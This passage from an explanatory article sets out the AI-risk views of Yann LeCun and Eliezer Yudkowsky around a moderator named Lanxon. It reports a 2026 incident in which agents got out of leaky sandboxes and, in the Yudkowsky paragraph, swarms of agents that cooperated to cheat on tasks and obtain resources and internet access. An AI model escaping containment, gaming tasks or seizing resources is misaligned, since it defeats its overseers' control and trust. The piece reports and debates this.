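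LeCun has adjusted his claims a little, allowing two large exceptions. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean journalist Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He still called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. He has left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", which are meant to learn how physical surroundings behave and predict what will happen next. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he explained the move and again called language models a dead end.

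LeCun is no more worried about extinction than he was in Dubai. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but his case for safety has always relied on engineers building good safeguards, and one of the world's leading laboratories had failed to do so.

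Yudkowsky hasn't softened his position either. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2025) wrote that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", though a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert it. A bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares followed that September. They saw the events of 2026 as confirmation, describing swarms of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. The same events also count somewhat against the premise about the first critical try, because the agents misbehaved seriously and everyone survived to investigate. It is still unknown whether the lessons will carry over to much more capable systems.

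### Lanxon's own view

Lanxon has made no known public statement on whether AI threatens humanity, and his part in both conversations was to ask the questions. His opinion can't be inferred from his guests, since one expects extinction and the other finds the idea absurd, and it isn't known who chose either guest. It can't be inferred from the title "Will AI Lead Us to Our End?" either. In his other session at the summit, "Governments and the Digital Future: Are We Prepared?", he appeared with Shawn Edwards, Bloomberg's chief technology officer.
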